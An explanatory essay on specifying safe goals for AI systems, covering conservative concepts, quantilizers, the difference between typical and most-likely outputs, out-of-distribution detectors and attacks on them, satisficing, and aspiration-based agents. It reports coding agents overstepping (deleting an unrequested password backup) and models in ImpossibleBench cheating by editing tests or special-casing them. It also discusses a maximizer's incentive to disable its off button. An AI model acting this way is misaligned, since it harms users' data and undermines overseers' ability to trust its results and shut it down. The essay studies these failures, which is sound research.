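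The machine can't make every burrito that b might produce, so it could draw only from the feasible set f, the burritos it can make, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. But if the only burritos it can make contain dangerous nanomachines, the machine is certain to make one after the rescaling, even though b gives them only a tiny nonzero probability.

Taylor measures this danger in "bits of unnaturalness", defined as −log₂ of the probability that a random burrito from b is feasible. Sampling from the feasible burritos has 1 bit of unnaturalness if the machine can make half of all natural burritos, and 10 bits if it can make one in 1,024. For any other distribution d over burritos, the number of bits k is the base-2 logarithm of the largest density ratio d(x)/b(x), so no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely under d as under b.

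This gives a limit on harm. Let c(x) be the harm a burrito does, which is never negative. Then the expected harm under d satisfies

E_d[c] = Σ d(x)c(x) ≤ Σ 2^k b(x)c(x) = 2^k E_b[c].

The designer only needs to know that ordinary burritos rarely cause harm, not what the possible harms are. If an ordinary burrito has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, a burrito drawn with 10 bits of unnaturalness has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance. At 20 bits, the upper bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

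A limit of twenty bits is small enough to cause paralysis, because any new way of making burritos produces ones that older methods almost never produced, even if they are wholesome. If a machine rolls its tortillas so evenly that only one handmade burrito in a billion would match, that evenness alone takes 30 bits. A designer who insists on a useful limit may get a machine that can make only near-copies of existing burritos, or none at all. Taylor found no clear way to separate the harmless departures from the dangerous ones.

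The bits also add up, so a thousand burritos drawn independently at 1 bit each can have 1,000 bits as a batch. This doesn't matter much if each burrito does its harm separately, since the expected total harm is at most twice that of a thousand ordinary burritos. But it removes the protection against harms that depend on how the burritos combine. Taylor worried that enough samples would reveal most of the distribution d, which could itself contain a dangerous message.

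In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017), Stuart Armstrong argued that the measure can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose cosmic radiation had raised the carbon-14 in every example burrito and has since faded. An ordinary burrito no longer fits the learned distribution, so the feasible set is infinitely unnatural. But some examples contained scraps of tin foil, so the distribution allows a little metal. If the designer lets the machine add metal nanomachines that filter out other carbon until the carbon-14 level looks right, the measured unnaturalness falls.

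Taylor replied that burritos full of nanomachines would surely be very unnatural too. Armstrong agreed, but said that nanomachine burritos were only improbable, whereas ordinary burritos were ruled out. He conceded that a better example might exist. In Taylor's version no burrito has a probability of exactly zero, so the outcome would depend on which of two very small probabilities was larger. The general worry remains that if the examples share an accidental feature, strong optimization may reproduce it when ordinary methods can't.

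### When people move to meet the boundary

A system that pursues a goal will try to produce whatever the goal accepts, so the goal does more than sort things. Learning theorists have studied a human version of this situation, in which people see a published rule and change themselves to satisfy it. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, and Sharma and Sun (2025) extended it in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*.

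Suppose a student is qualified for a school if her ability is at least 70, and any student can raise her actual ability by up to 5 points by studying. The school wants to admit only qualified students, but it doesn't know the right threshold and publishes a cutoff of 73. A student at 71 is already qualified but below the cutoff, so she studies, reaches 73 and gets in. A student at 69 does the same and becomes qualified along the way. A student at 66 can reach only 71, so she doesn't study, and the school correctly rejects her. The cutoff is too high, but it produces no false positives or false negatives.

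Any cutoff from 70 to 75 works equally well. If the school chose 68, a student at 65 could study her way in and still be unqualified. If it chose 77, students between 70 and 72 would be qualified but unable to reach it. In general, with a true threshold θ and a possible improvement of r, the school makes no errors if its cutoff lies between θ and θ + r. (The model doesn't count the effort of the student at 71, who had to study for a place she already deserved.)

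The school can find such a cutoff by using the lowest score of any past student who proved to be qualified. That score can't be below 70, and it exceeds 75 only if no past student scored between 70 and 75. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance of that with 90 records is about 1 percent. The school therefore has about a 99 percent chance of making no errors, which is not normally possible with a finite number of records.

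This cutoff is again the most specific rule that fits the acceptable examples. Sharma and Sun prove that a family of rules is learnable in this way, however people can move, exactly when it meets two conditions. The family must not be too rich, and any set of examples with at least one unacceptable case must have a least rule, which accepts only cases that every other fitting rule also accepts. This result assumes that the learner has to publish a rule from the family.

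Without that restriction, even memorizing the examples can work. The concept that admitted only 10,000 scanned screwdrivers was useless to a machine that couldn't copy any of them. But a list of accepted examples makes almost no errors if nearly every acceptable person can move far enough to match one exactly, and it makes fewer errors the further people can move.

These results assume that people really improve. Reddy, Manwani and colleagues (2026) state the assumption in terms of outcomes, requiring that the relation between someone's features and her results stay the same after she changes her features. If students can instead fake up to 5 points, the student at 69 fakes a 73 and gets in unqualified. A school that knows about the faking can still sort students correctly, but only with a cutoff of exactly 75, so it loses its 5-point margin for error. If students can fake any score, every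 unqualified student can pass as one the school accepts. An AI system that makes a good burrito is like the student who studies, and one that fools the camera is like the student who fakes, which is another reason to draw the boundary around causes.

The distance people can move also matters, because the cutoff can safely exceed the true threshold by at most that distance. Attias and colleagues consider the extreme case in which anyone can become anything. A rule that accepts only one example, known to be acceptable, then makes no errors, since everyone can move to it. But if a rule has a single false positive, every rejected person may move there. A very capable optimizer is close to this extreme, so it can easily meet a narrow target but can also reach nearly any point the rule accepts by mistake.

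Finally, the family of candidate rules must include the true boundary. Attias and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, a rule that makes no errors before people move can misclassify half of them afterward. For example, suppose the only available rule accepts scores from 25 to 75, and the truth is the same except that a score of exactly 60 is unacceptable. Nobody drawn at random from a continuous range scores exactly 60, so tests show no errors. But if the half of the population outside the range moves to 60, the rule wrongly accepts all of them. The thin spike in Cross and colleagues' continuous worlds had the same effect.

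Requiring most of the plausible rules to agree doesn't provide enough protection either. Sharma and Sun describe a case in which each of many neighboring positions is rejected by only one of these rules. A majority vote accepts all of the positions, including the one that is truly unacceptable, and a person who moves there causes the same mistake round after round. Sharma and Sun therefore require more agreement when people can move to more places. If each person has nine options, nine tenths of the surviving rules must agree before the learner accepts a position.

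Attias and colleagues ran experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Classifiers with a heavier penalty for false positives often made more errors at first, but their errors fell quickly as the simulated people improved, in some cases to zero.

### Objections

Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts were needed. He distinguished two readings of the burrito task. In the first, the designer hopes that the system will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as she intended, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, a burrito is whatever a judge would call a burrito given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can actually run. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the judge's rewards already give the system a strong incentive to learn it and stick to it, so designers don't need to build the caution in.

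Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from a few burritos looked much easier than building such a judge, which would have to recognise every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether the judge was supposed to be immune to tampering and to poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judges. If it checks 1 percent of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the producer does, and still use half as much as the producer overall. It could also inspect the system's reasoning and check plans before the system carries them out. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

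The results on closures give some support to Christiano's pessimism about the first reading. They rule out false positives only if the true boundary is in the family, and choosing a family that contains it without making the closure useless is much of the work of getting the concept to generalize. But the results don't provide a judge, and for a designer who can't build one, a narrow concept may still be the better choice.

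One reader of the Arbital page suggested that a conservative concept is just a classifier designed with a strong emphasis on avoiding false positives. Another wrote this as a formula that adds the false negative rate and a penalty for complexity to 100 times the false positive rate. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the description gives no method for achieving this when the training data are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

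He seems to be right about that formula. If the training data contain no poisoned burritos, a rule that accepts them produces no false positives from doing so, and multiplying the penalty for false positives by a hundred has no effect. The complexity penalty also counts against adding a clause about poison. The most specific rule can still exclude a poison that never appeared in the data, because it excludes anything that no acceptable example supports. The objection does succeed against treating a heavy penalty alone as a conservative concept.

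A strong optimizer may still find whatever dangerous members a narrow concept has, as *Goodhart's Curse* warns. Arbital raises the same problem and suggests two remedies. One is to have the system flag unusual products, or unusual steps in its plans, and ask the user before going ahead, which helps only if the user can recognise the danger. The other is to treat a product as unusual if it is the only member of the concept with some special property that the system was looking for. But anything the system plans is special in at least one way, because the system planned it, so this test might reject everything.

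## Why the outcome that scores as most typical need not be typical

A system that flags unusual products needs a measure of how usual each product is. The outcome with the highest score on such a measure can be very strange, even if the measure is exactly right, so having the system make the most usual burrito it can may be less safe than it seems.

### The likeliest outcome

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is less than one in 10^22, so nobody should expect to see it. Getting exactly 60 heads is far more likely than getting 100, because about 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100. About 97 percent of the time, the number of heads falls between 50 and 70.

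Information theorists call the outcomes that actually tend to occur the typical set. The information content of an outcome x is −log₂ p(x), so less likely outcomes contain more information. The entropy H is the average information content per flip. A run of N flips is in the typical set if

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log₂ p(x) ≤ H + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For this coin, H is about 0.97 bits. With a tolerance of 0.06, the typical set contains exactly the runs with 50 to 70 heads. A run of 100 heads has only 0.74 bits per flip, so the definition excludes it for being too probable. Whatever the tolerance, the chance that a run lands in the typical set approaches 1 as the runs get longer.

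The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Take 1,000 independent measurements, each from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most likely point is the one where every measurement is 0. A sample's distance from that point is the square root of the sum of its 1,000 squared measurements. Those squares average about 1, so the distance is about 31.6, and nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The density at the center is about 10^217 times the density where the samples lie. But a tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, points out that probability depends on density times volume, and there is very little volume near the center. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bell curve over images whose most likely image is plain gray, although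 its samples never look like that image.

In the comments on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a reader suggested making burritos with low information content relative to good recipes. Taylor replied that most of the information in a burrito comes from thermal disorder, so the ones with the least would be "small, cold, crystalline ones." A small burrito has fewer atoms to describe, and in a cold crystal the positions of a few atoms predict the rest. A machine that maximized probability would therefore make a small, frozen burrito instead of a typical one.

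In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the German translation that a trained model scored as most likely for each sentence in a standard English test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty translation. The model worked acceptably only because translation systems normally search roughly. They extend a limited number of promising partial translations, and they usually miss the top-scoring output even when they keep 100 of these.

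*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) describes a sampler that steers diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, toward images with high likelihood. Depending on the noise level at which the steering began, the sampler produced blank images, cartoons or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. In one test, none of the 512 ordinary samples drawn at each of several noise levels had as high a likelihood as the steered image. Blurring a photograph always raised its likelihood.

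Karczewski and colleagues also report a 97 percent correlation between an image's likelihood and how little information it contains, measured by the size of its compressed file. They had blurred six sevenths of the images in that comparison, which probably strengthened the correlation.

### Learned measures of familiarity

A designer might use likelihood only to reject products that score too low, but this can fail even when nobody is searching for errors. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs took an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to encode, and the house numbers took 2.39 (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood).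 Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not score the photographs higher. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the failure is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. Yet models trained on the photographs never generate house numbers, just as the coin never produces 100 heads.

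Classifiers have a different problem, which is that they can be very confident about inputs far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a very common type of neural network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score changes at a constant rate in any given direction. Moving in one direction eventually leads into a region that goes on forever, where the gap between the top class's score and the others almost always grows in proportion to the distance traveled. If there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, 100 units add 10 to the gap, and a gap of 10 corresponds to 99.995 percent confidence.

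The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers behave differently. If a classifier's scores depend on distance to the training examples and fade to zero far from all of them, its confidence there falls to the level of a random guess.

Larger models and newer detectors have not removed the difficulty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers with several measures of confidence. They set each threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, and on average more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones passed too. Even the largest model let through about a third or more of a set of texture images. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes either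 from a dog, so it may confidently call a dog a truck. Adding an "anything else" class helps only if the new cases resemble the examples of "anything else" in the training data, and a designer who tries to list poisons has the same problem.

### Optimizing against the detector

Nobody had designed the unfamiliar images in those tests to get past the detectors. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) adjusted the pixels of unfamiliar images in 40 steps to raise each detector's familiarity score. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 percent.

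They also proposed a defense called ROSS, which adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy, and takes the median. Scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more between copies, so ROSS gives a bonus for stable scores, but only when the median is already high.

The table shows how often a detector scored a random familiar image above a random altered one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 or from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The standard detector uses the classifier's probability for its top class, and the ROSS column shows the version that did best under the strongest attack.

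| Familiar images | Largest change per pixel | Standard detector | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 25% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 43% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 22% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 6% | 45% |

At the strongest setting on CIFAR-10, the standard detector scored altered unfamiliar images as more familiar than real familiar images 96 percent of the time. A system that chose whichever image scored as most familiar would nearly always choose an unfamiliar one.

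ROSS does much better, but it is still close to guessing under the strongest attack. The attack followed the gradient of the underlying score rather than that of ROSS as a whole, so ROSS may do worse against an optimizer that targets it directly. All these attacks could make only small changes to an existing image, whereas a system that designs burritos from scratch has far more freedom.

### Tests for typicality

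One remedy is to reject outcomes that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) propose a test that does this for batches of images. It rejects a batch if the batch's average information content is too far above or below the model's entropy. They set the tolerance using familiar images kept out of training.

With a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the test rejected 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1 percent of batches of familiar images. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the test failed completely to detect CIFAR-10 photographs, because they had almost the same likelihoods as the faces.

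An optimizer can easily pass this test with an unusual outcome, because the test checks only one number. With the biased coin, a run of 60 heads followed by 40 tails passes perfectly. In the example with 1,000 measurements, so does a point with one measurement of 31.6 and 999 zeros, although a single measurement of 31.6 would practically never occur. The typical set contains nearly everything that chance will produce, but it also includes unusual outcomes like these.

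Li and colleagues add that the choice of what to measure is partly arbitrary. The point with 1,000 zeros looks very unusual if a test measures distance from the center, but normal if it measures the average of the 1,000 values, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample.

Newer tests check more than one number. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the noise that a generative model would turn into a given image fits a bell curve. Such a test should catch the point with 999 zeros. But a test that ignored the order of the values would still accept 1,000 bell-curve values sorted from smallest to largest. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on one or a few summary numbers, and proposes recording the likelihood at every node of a model instead. This should be harder for an optimizer to exploit,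 though the method tests batches of data rather than single objects.

### Certified limits on confidence

Certified methods come closer to what an under-inclusive goal needs, because they limit the score at every point in a region rather than on average. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with two simple density models, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones. In their experiments they gave the two kinds of input equal weight, so with M classes the confidence that an input x belongs to class y is

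[p(y | x, familiar) p(x | familiar) + (1/M) p(x | unfamiliar)] / [p(x | familiar) + p(x | unfamiliar)].

The density for unfamiliar inputs is wider, so far from the training data it outweighs the density for familiar ones. Confidence there falls toward 1/M, the same as a random guess among M classes. The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence for any input within a chosen distance of a given point. When Meinke and Hein started from random noise and maximized confidence within such regions, every other detector they tested failed on at least one dataset.

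Other researchers have obtained related guarantees. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score dominates far from the data. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculate the highest confidence that any small change to an unfamiliar image could produce, and train the network to reduce that confidence.

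These guarantees cover inputs very far from the data and small neighborhoods around particular unfamiliar inputs, but not the large space between them. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also reported that the certified methods of the time could not compete in practice with networks trained directly on attacked images when each pixel could change by 8/255. Low confidence far from the data does not protect against a poisoned burrito, because it is very close to the good ones by most measures.

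### Drawing instead of searching

Taylor proposed drawing a burrito at random from a learned distribution, which avoids the problem with picking the most likely one. Even if the distribution assigns a very high density to some strange burritos, a random draw will almost never pick one as long as their total probability is tiny.

This protection depends on using the samples with little or no selection. Someone who generates a huge number of samples and keeps the one with the highest likelihood is searching again, only less efficiently. A random sample also gives an ordinary burrito rather than an especially good one, so a designer who wants better results has to allow some selection.

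The protection a typicality measure gives the designer therefore depends mainly on where the candidates come from. Suppose a trusted kitchen makes one bad burrito in 10,000, and a poor detector passes 95 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad. About one in 16,000 of those that pass will be bad, almost entirely because the kitchen was already safe. Suppose instead that a system can search freely among a trillion bad burrito designs, and a superb detector passes only one in a million of them. A million bad designs still pass, and the system needs to find only one that scores higher than every good burrito.

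## What a maximizer does with a narrow target

Suppose every car that a designer's goal counts as properly painted is one she would be happy with. A maximizer can still do a lot of damage on the way to producing those cars, while making sure it has succeeded, or after finding that it can't.

### Extreme means and side effects

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. The broom's goal seems modest because a full cauldron gets the highest possible score, but the goal doesn't restrict how the broom fills it. A maximizer would divert a river through the house instead of carrying buckets from a well if the river were even slightly more likely to fill the cauldron.

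Side effects can also continue after the work is done. Yudkowsky imagines a system that paints cars pink using tiny machines, which keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. If the goal describes only cars, the system has fully achieved it. An "abort" button would help only if it stopped the machines as well as the system that built them.

The designer could add a penalty for changing anything else. A system that minimizes this penalty as hard as it can may do so in strange ways, such as freezing everything within reach or altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new paint.

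Coding agents already produce the right result with unwanted side effects. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products 500 harmless tasks and recorded every action the user had not authorized. One task was to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and an old-looking backup with the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

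In a set of matched tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1 percent of tasks when the request didn't. Explicit limits therefore seem to work well for whatever the designer remembers to mention. Qu and colleagues consider the zero misleading as a measure of the agent's judgement, because the agent may simply have matched its actions to the text. The 17.1 percent figure is a better guide to how the agent will behave in situations the designer forgot to cover.

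*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of 19.51 percent across 20 combinations of agent and model. Both benchmarks use tasks that tempt agents to overstep, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

### The last one percent

If a goal scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose carrying buckets succeeds with probability 0.99. A more elaborate plan adds a spare water supply, constant inspection for leaks and a guard at the door, and succeeds with probability 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0099, but a maximizer with no other goal will choose the elaborate plan regardless of the effect on other people. If it then finds a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999, it will choose that one instead.

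The designer can stop this by penalizing effort. If the penalty for the extra effort is c, measured on the same scale as success, the elaborate plan scores 0.9999 − c. The simple plan scores 0.99, so the system rejects the elaborate plan whenever c is greater than 0.0099. No precaution can add more than 0.01 to the simple plan's score, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a small penalty on effort therefore rules out every precaution that takes a lot of effort.

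For example, suppose the chance of failure starts at 0.01, and each inspection halves what remains but carries a penalty of 0.001. The first inspection adds 0.005 to the probability of success, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth about 0.0006, so the system stops after three. Without the penalty, it would never have a reason to stop.

The penalty on effort has to cover the kinds of effort that matter. If the designer penalizes only the system's own computing time, the system can hire guards or build a second machine to do the inspecting. A measure of effort is a proxy too, and a maximizer will look for precautions that the measure undercounts. If the penalty outweighs the reward for filling the cauldron, the system will do nothing.

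The system can fail by being switched off. If there is a 0.5 percent chance that somebody will stop the broom before it finishes, disabling the off button raises the probability of success by about 0.5 percentage points, as much as the first inspection does. Soares considers changing the system's goal to suspending itself when somebody presses the button. The system then has a reason to influence whether anybody presses the button. Setting the two goals' expected scores equal removes that reason, but it also makes the system behave as if nobody will press the button, so the system has no reason to keep the button working.

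The system may also be unsure whether its product counts as a success. Christiano suggested that it could make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky doubted that this was much safer. If the good examples are fresh and the bad ones are stale, the most certain success may be an object with no trace of staleness, unlike any real burrito. Or it may be a weird object whose appearance makes people absolutely sure it is a burrito.

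### Choosing among successes

If several plans are equally likely to succeed, the system needs another criterion to choose between them, such as cost or speed. That criterion can push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. For example, the cheapest paint in the right shade of pink may be poisonous.

A second criterion also tends to push results to the edge of the specified set, where small errors matter. Suppose a burrito is safe if its filling reaches at least 74°C. A system told to reach that temperature with as little energy as possible will aim for exactly 74°C. If the actual temperature varies around the target with a standard deviation of 1°C and the system ignores this, half the burritos will be too cold. A deliberately narrower goal of at least 77°C adds a safety margin, so only about 1 in 740 will fall below 74°C.

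### Targets out of reach

A maximizer keeps trying even when success becomes very unlikely. If every sensible plan has no chance of success and a reckless one has a one-in-a-billion chance, it picks the reckless one, regardless of what happens if that plan fails. Narrowing the goal makes this situation more common, because some outcomes the system could have reached no longer count as success.

The designer might give partial credit for coming close. But near misses are outside the specified set, so they may be unacceptable even if the designer has checked that every success is acceptable. A car in almost the right pink is fine, but a burrito that meets 99 out of 100 conditions could be poisonous if the one it fails is the condition that rules out ricin.

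Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested what language models do when they can't legitimately succeed. They took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written instructions and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed the tests had cheated.

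OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the larger software tasks in which one test's expected answer had been altered, and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the short programming problems with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded, or counted a test's calls to the program and changed the answer accordingly.

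Three changes reduced the cheating:

- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate on short problems with contradictory tests from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the larger tasks, the difference between looser and stricter instructions was only 66 percent against 54 percent.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- Letting the model stop and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks from 54 percent to 9 percent, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 percent to 12 percent. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

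The third change gives the system an acceptable way to fail, which is especially important when the goal is narrow. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but researchers are still studying the problem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes agents that keep reasoning and using tools after success has become impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses impossible tasks to study agents that set up software, because any success they report must come from an unintended shortcut.

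### Keeping to familiar plans

A conservative concept restricts what counts as a burrito, while conservative planning restricts how the system makes one, by preferring methods that resemble those people already use or have approved. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that has seen ordinary burritos would cook one rather than build it with nanotechnology, unless nanotechnology were really necessary. If every human player in a video game walks, a conservative planner would move a box across the room on foot even if it could fly.

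When no familiar method works, the system can flag the unfamiliar step for approval. Yudkowsky wants it to ask the user before it develops any new technology or takes control of new resources.

This gives some protection against harmful means without requiring a list of them. Diverting a river is an unusual way to fill a cauldron, so the broom would avoid it even if nobody had thought to forbid it. It is also a backup if a penalty on side effects has a loophole, since a plan that exploits the loophole will probably contain very strange steps.

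Familiar methods can still be harmful. A system that is supposed to make people smile might give them heroin, a drug with a well-known effect. Ordinary steps can also add up to an extraordinary plan. Each purchase of a tin of paint is normal, but ten million of them would leave no paint for anybody else. The system therefore has to judge the plan as a whole, and almost every large plan is new in some respect.

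Asking for approval also has drawbacks. If a plan has 10,000 steps and the system flags the most unusual 1 percent, the user gets 100 questions and may stop reading them carefully.

Even so, the results for coding agents are encouraging. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the three products that let the agent act freely overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

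### Mild optimization and satisficing

A mild optimizer, which pursues its goal only until the result is good enough, paints one car pink and stops. If it also has to keep side effects small, it stops reducing them once they are reasonably small, so it is less likely to find a flaw in how the designer measured them.

Yudkowsky says a good definition should describe a system that doesn't try hard enough to find every loophole, and should not allow that system to build another that tries harder.

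The oldest candidate is satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer has an aspiration level and accepts any option that reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives two examples: an animal that needs enough food to survive the night, and a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether accepting a good enough option is different from optimizing. Simon objected in 1955 that optimizing demands too much of real decision makers. *We Are Optimizers* responds that accepting a good enough option can itself be part of the best overall strategy. The difference matters for a machine. Somebody who stops looking at apartments because looking is tiring would look at more if it were effortless. A fast computer can compare plans with very little effort, so a machine that stops only to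 save effort may search much further than a person would.

A designer could instead give the system a fixed rule, such as accepting any plan that succeeds with probability at least 0.95. The system then doesn't need to raise 0.99 to 0.9999, and if no plan reaches 0.95, it can report this and stop. If the system is meant to keep trying until it succeeds, the level has to be realistic. In the satisficing model of *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, exploration never settles when the level is too high.

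The rule's main weakness is that it also accepts a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success, however extreme the plan is. The rule doesn't determine which of the accepted plans the system will choose.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made a stronger objection in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He considered a satisficer that accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. If it can change its own program, one simple way to reach the required level is to turn itself into a maximizer, because

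E[U | an agent that maximizes U exists] ≥ E[U | an agent that satisfices U exists].

The maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes settles for less. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers can reliably rule out this kind of move, they should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down for 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

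One of several replies from Armstrong's readers was that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance ("turn down the 9") instead of judging each move separately. She would then act like a maximizer in this game without rewriting herself, but in games where many strategies reach her target, she could still choose any of them.

Another proposal was to put the limit into the utility function, such as by scoring 8 to 11 paperclips as 1 and any other number as 0. A system with this goal would not turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, because that would produce too many paperclips. Armstrong answered that such a system is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. It would again count its paperclips obsessively to remove the last one percent of doubt.

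A satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximizer to do the work. This may be worse, because the maximizer can keep going after the satisficer has met its goal.

The inequality shows that becoming or building a maximizer is often allowed, and Sally's case shows that it is sometimes required. Neither shows that a satisficer will usually do it, since a satisficer has no preference among the options that reach its target. Which one it picks depends on the order in which it considers them. If it starts with familiar plans, it may well accept one long before it considers rewriting itself, but then its safety comes from the search order rather than from satisficing. Taylor's quantilizer deals with this by choosing at random among actions from a trusted source. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the quantilizer, building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice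 without being a good way to quantilize.

### Aiming for a range

The SatisfIA project, whose members include the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, designs agents whose goals have both an upper and a lower limit. The project's introduction, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, begins with an agent that tries to make the expected value of some quantity exactly equal to a target, called its aspiration.

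The introduction describes an agent that goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there two times out of three and otherwise leaves it with nothing. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its aspiration is 4 apples. It could walk, then buy three apples with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3. Or it could take public transport and buy six if it arrives. Both plans yield 4 apples on average, although neither yields exactly 4 on any trip.

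In general, the agent calculates the lowest and highest averages it could achieve after each action. It then gives each action a new aspiration for the steps that follow, and chooses an action at random. It sets the probabilities and new aspirations so that each new aspiration is achievable and their average, weighted by the probabilities, equals the original aspiration. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original aspiration is achievable, the agent will meet it on average.

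*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities. The designer specifies a region of acceptable averages, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With d quantities, the agent finds d + 1 simple policies whose average results surround a point in that region, and uses them as a guide to what it can achieve. Computation grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions in the agent's model.

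An average can be acceptable even if every possible result is terrible. The project's introduction gives the example of an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that put the expected temperature exactly on target. The apple example has the same problem on a small scale. The variance is 2 for the agent that walks and 8 for the one that takes public transport, so a preference for low variance would favor walking.

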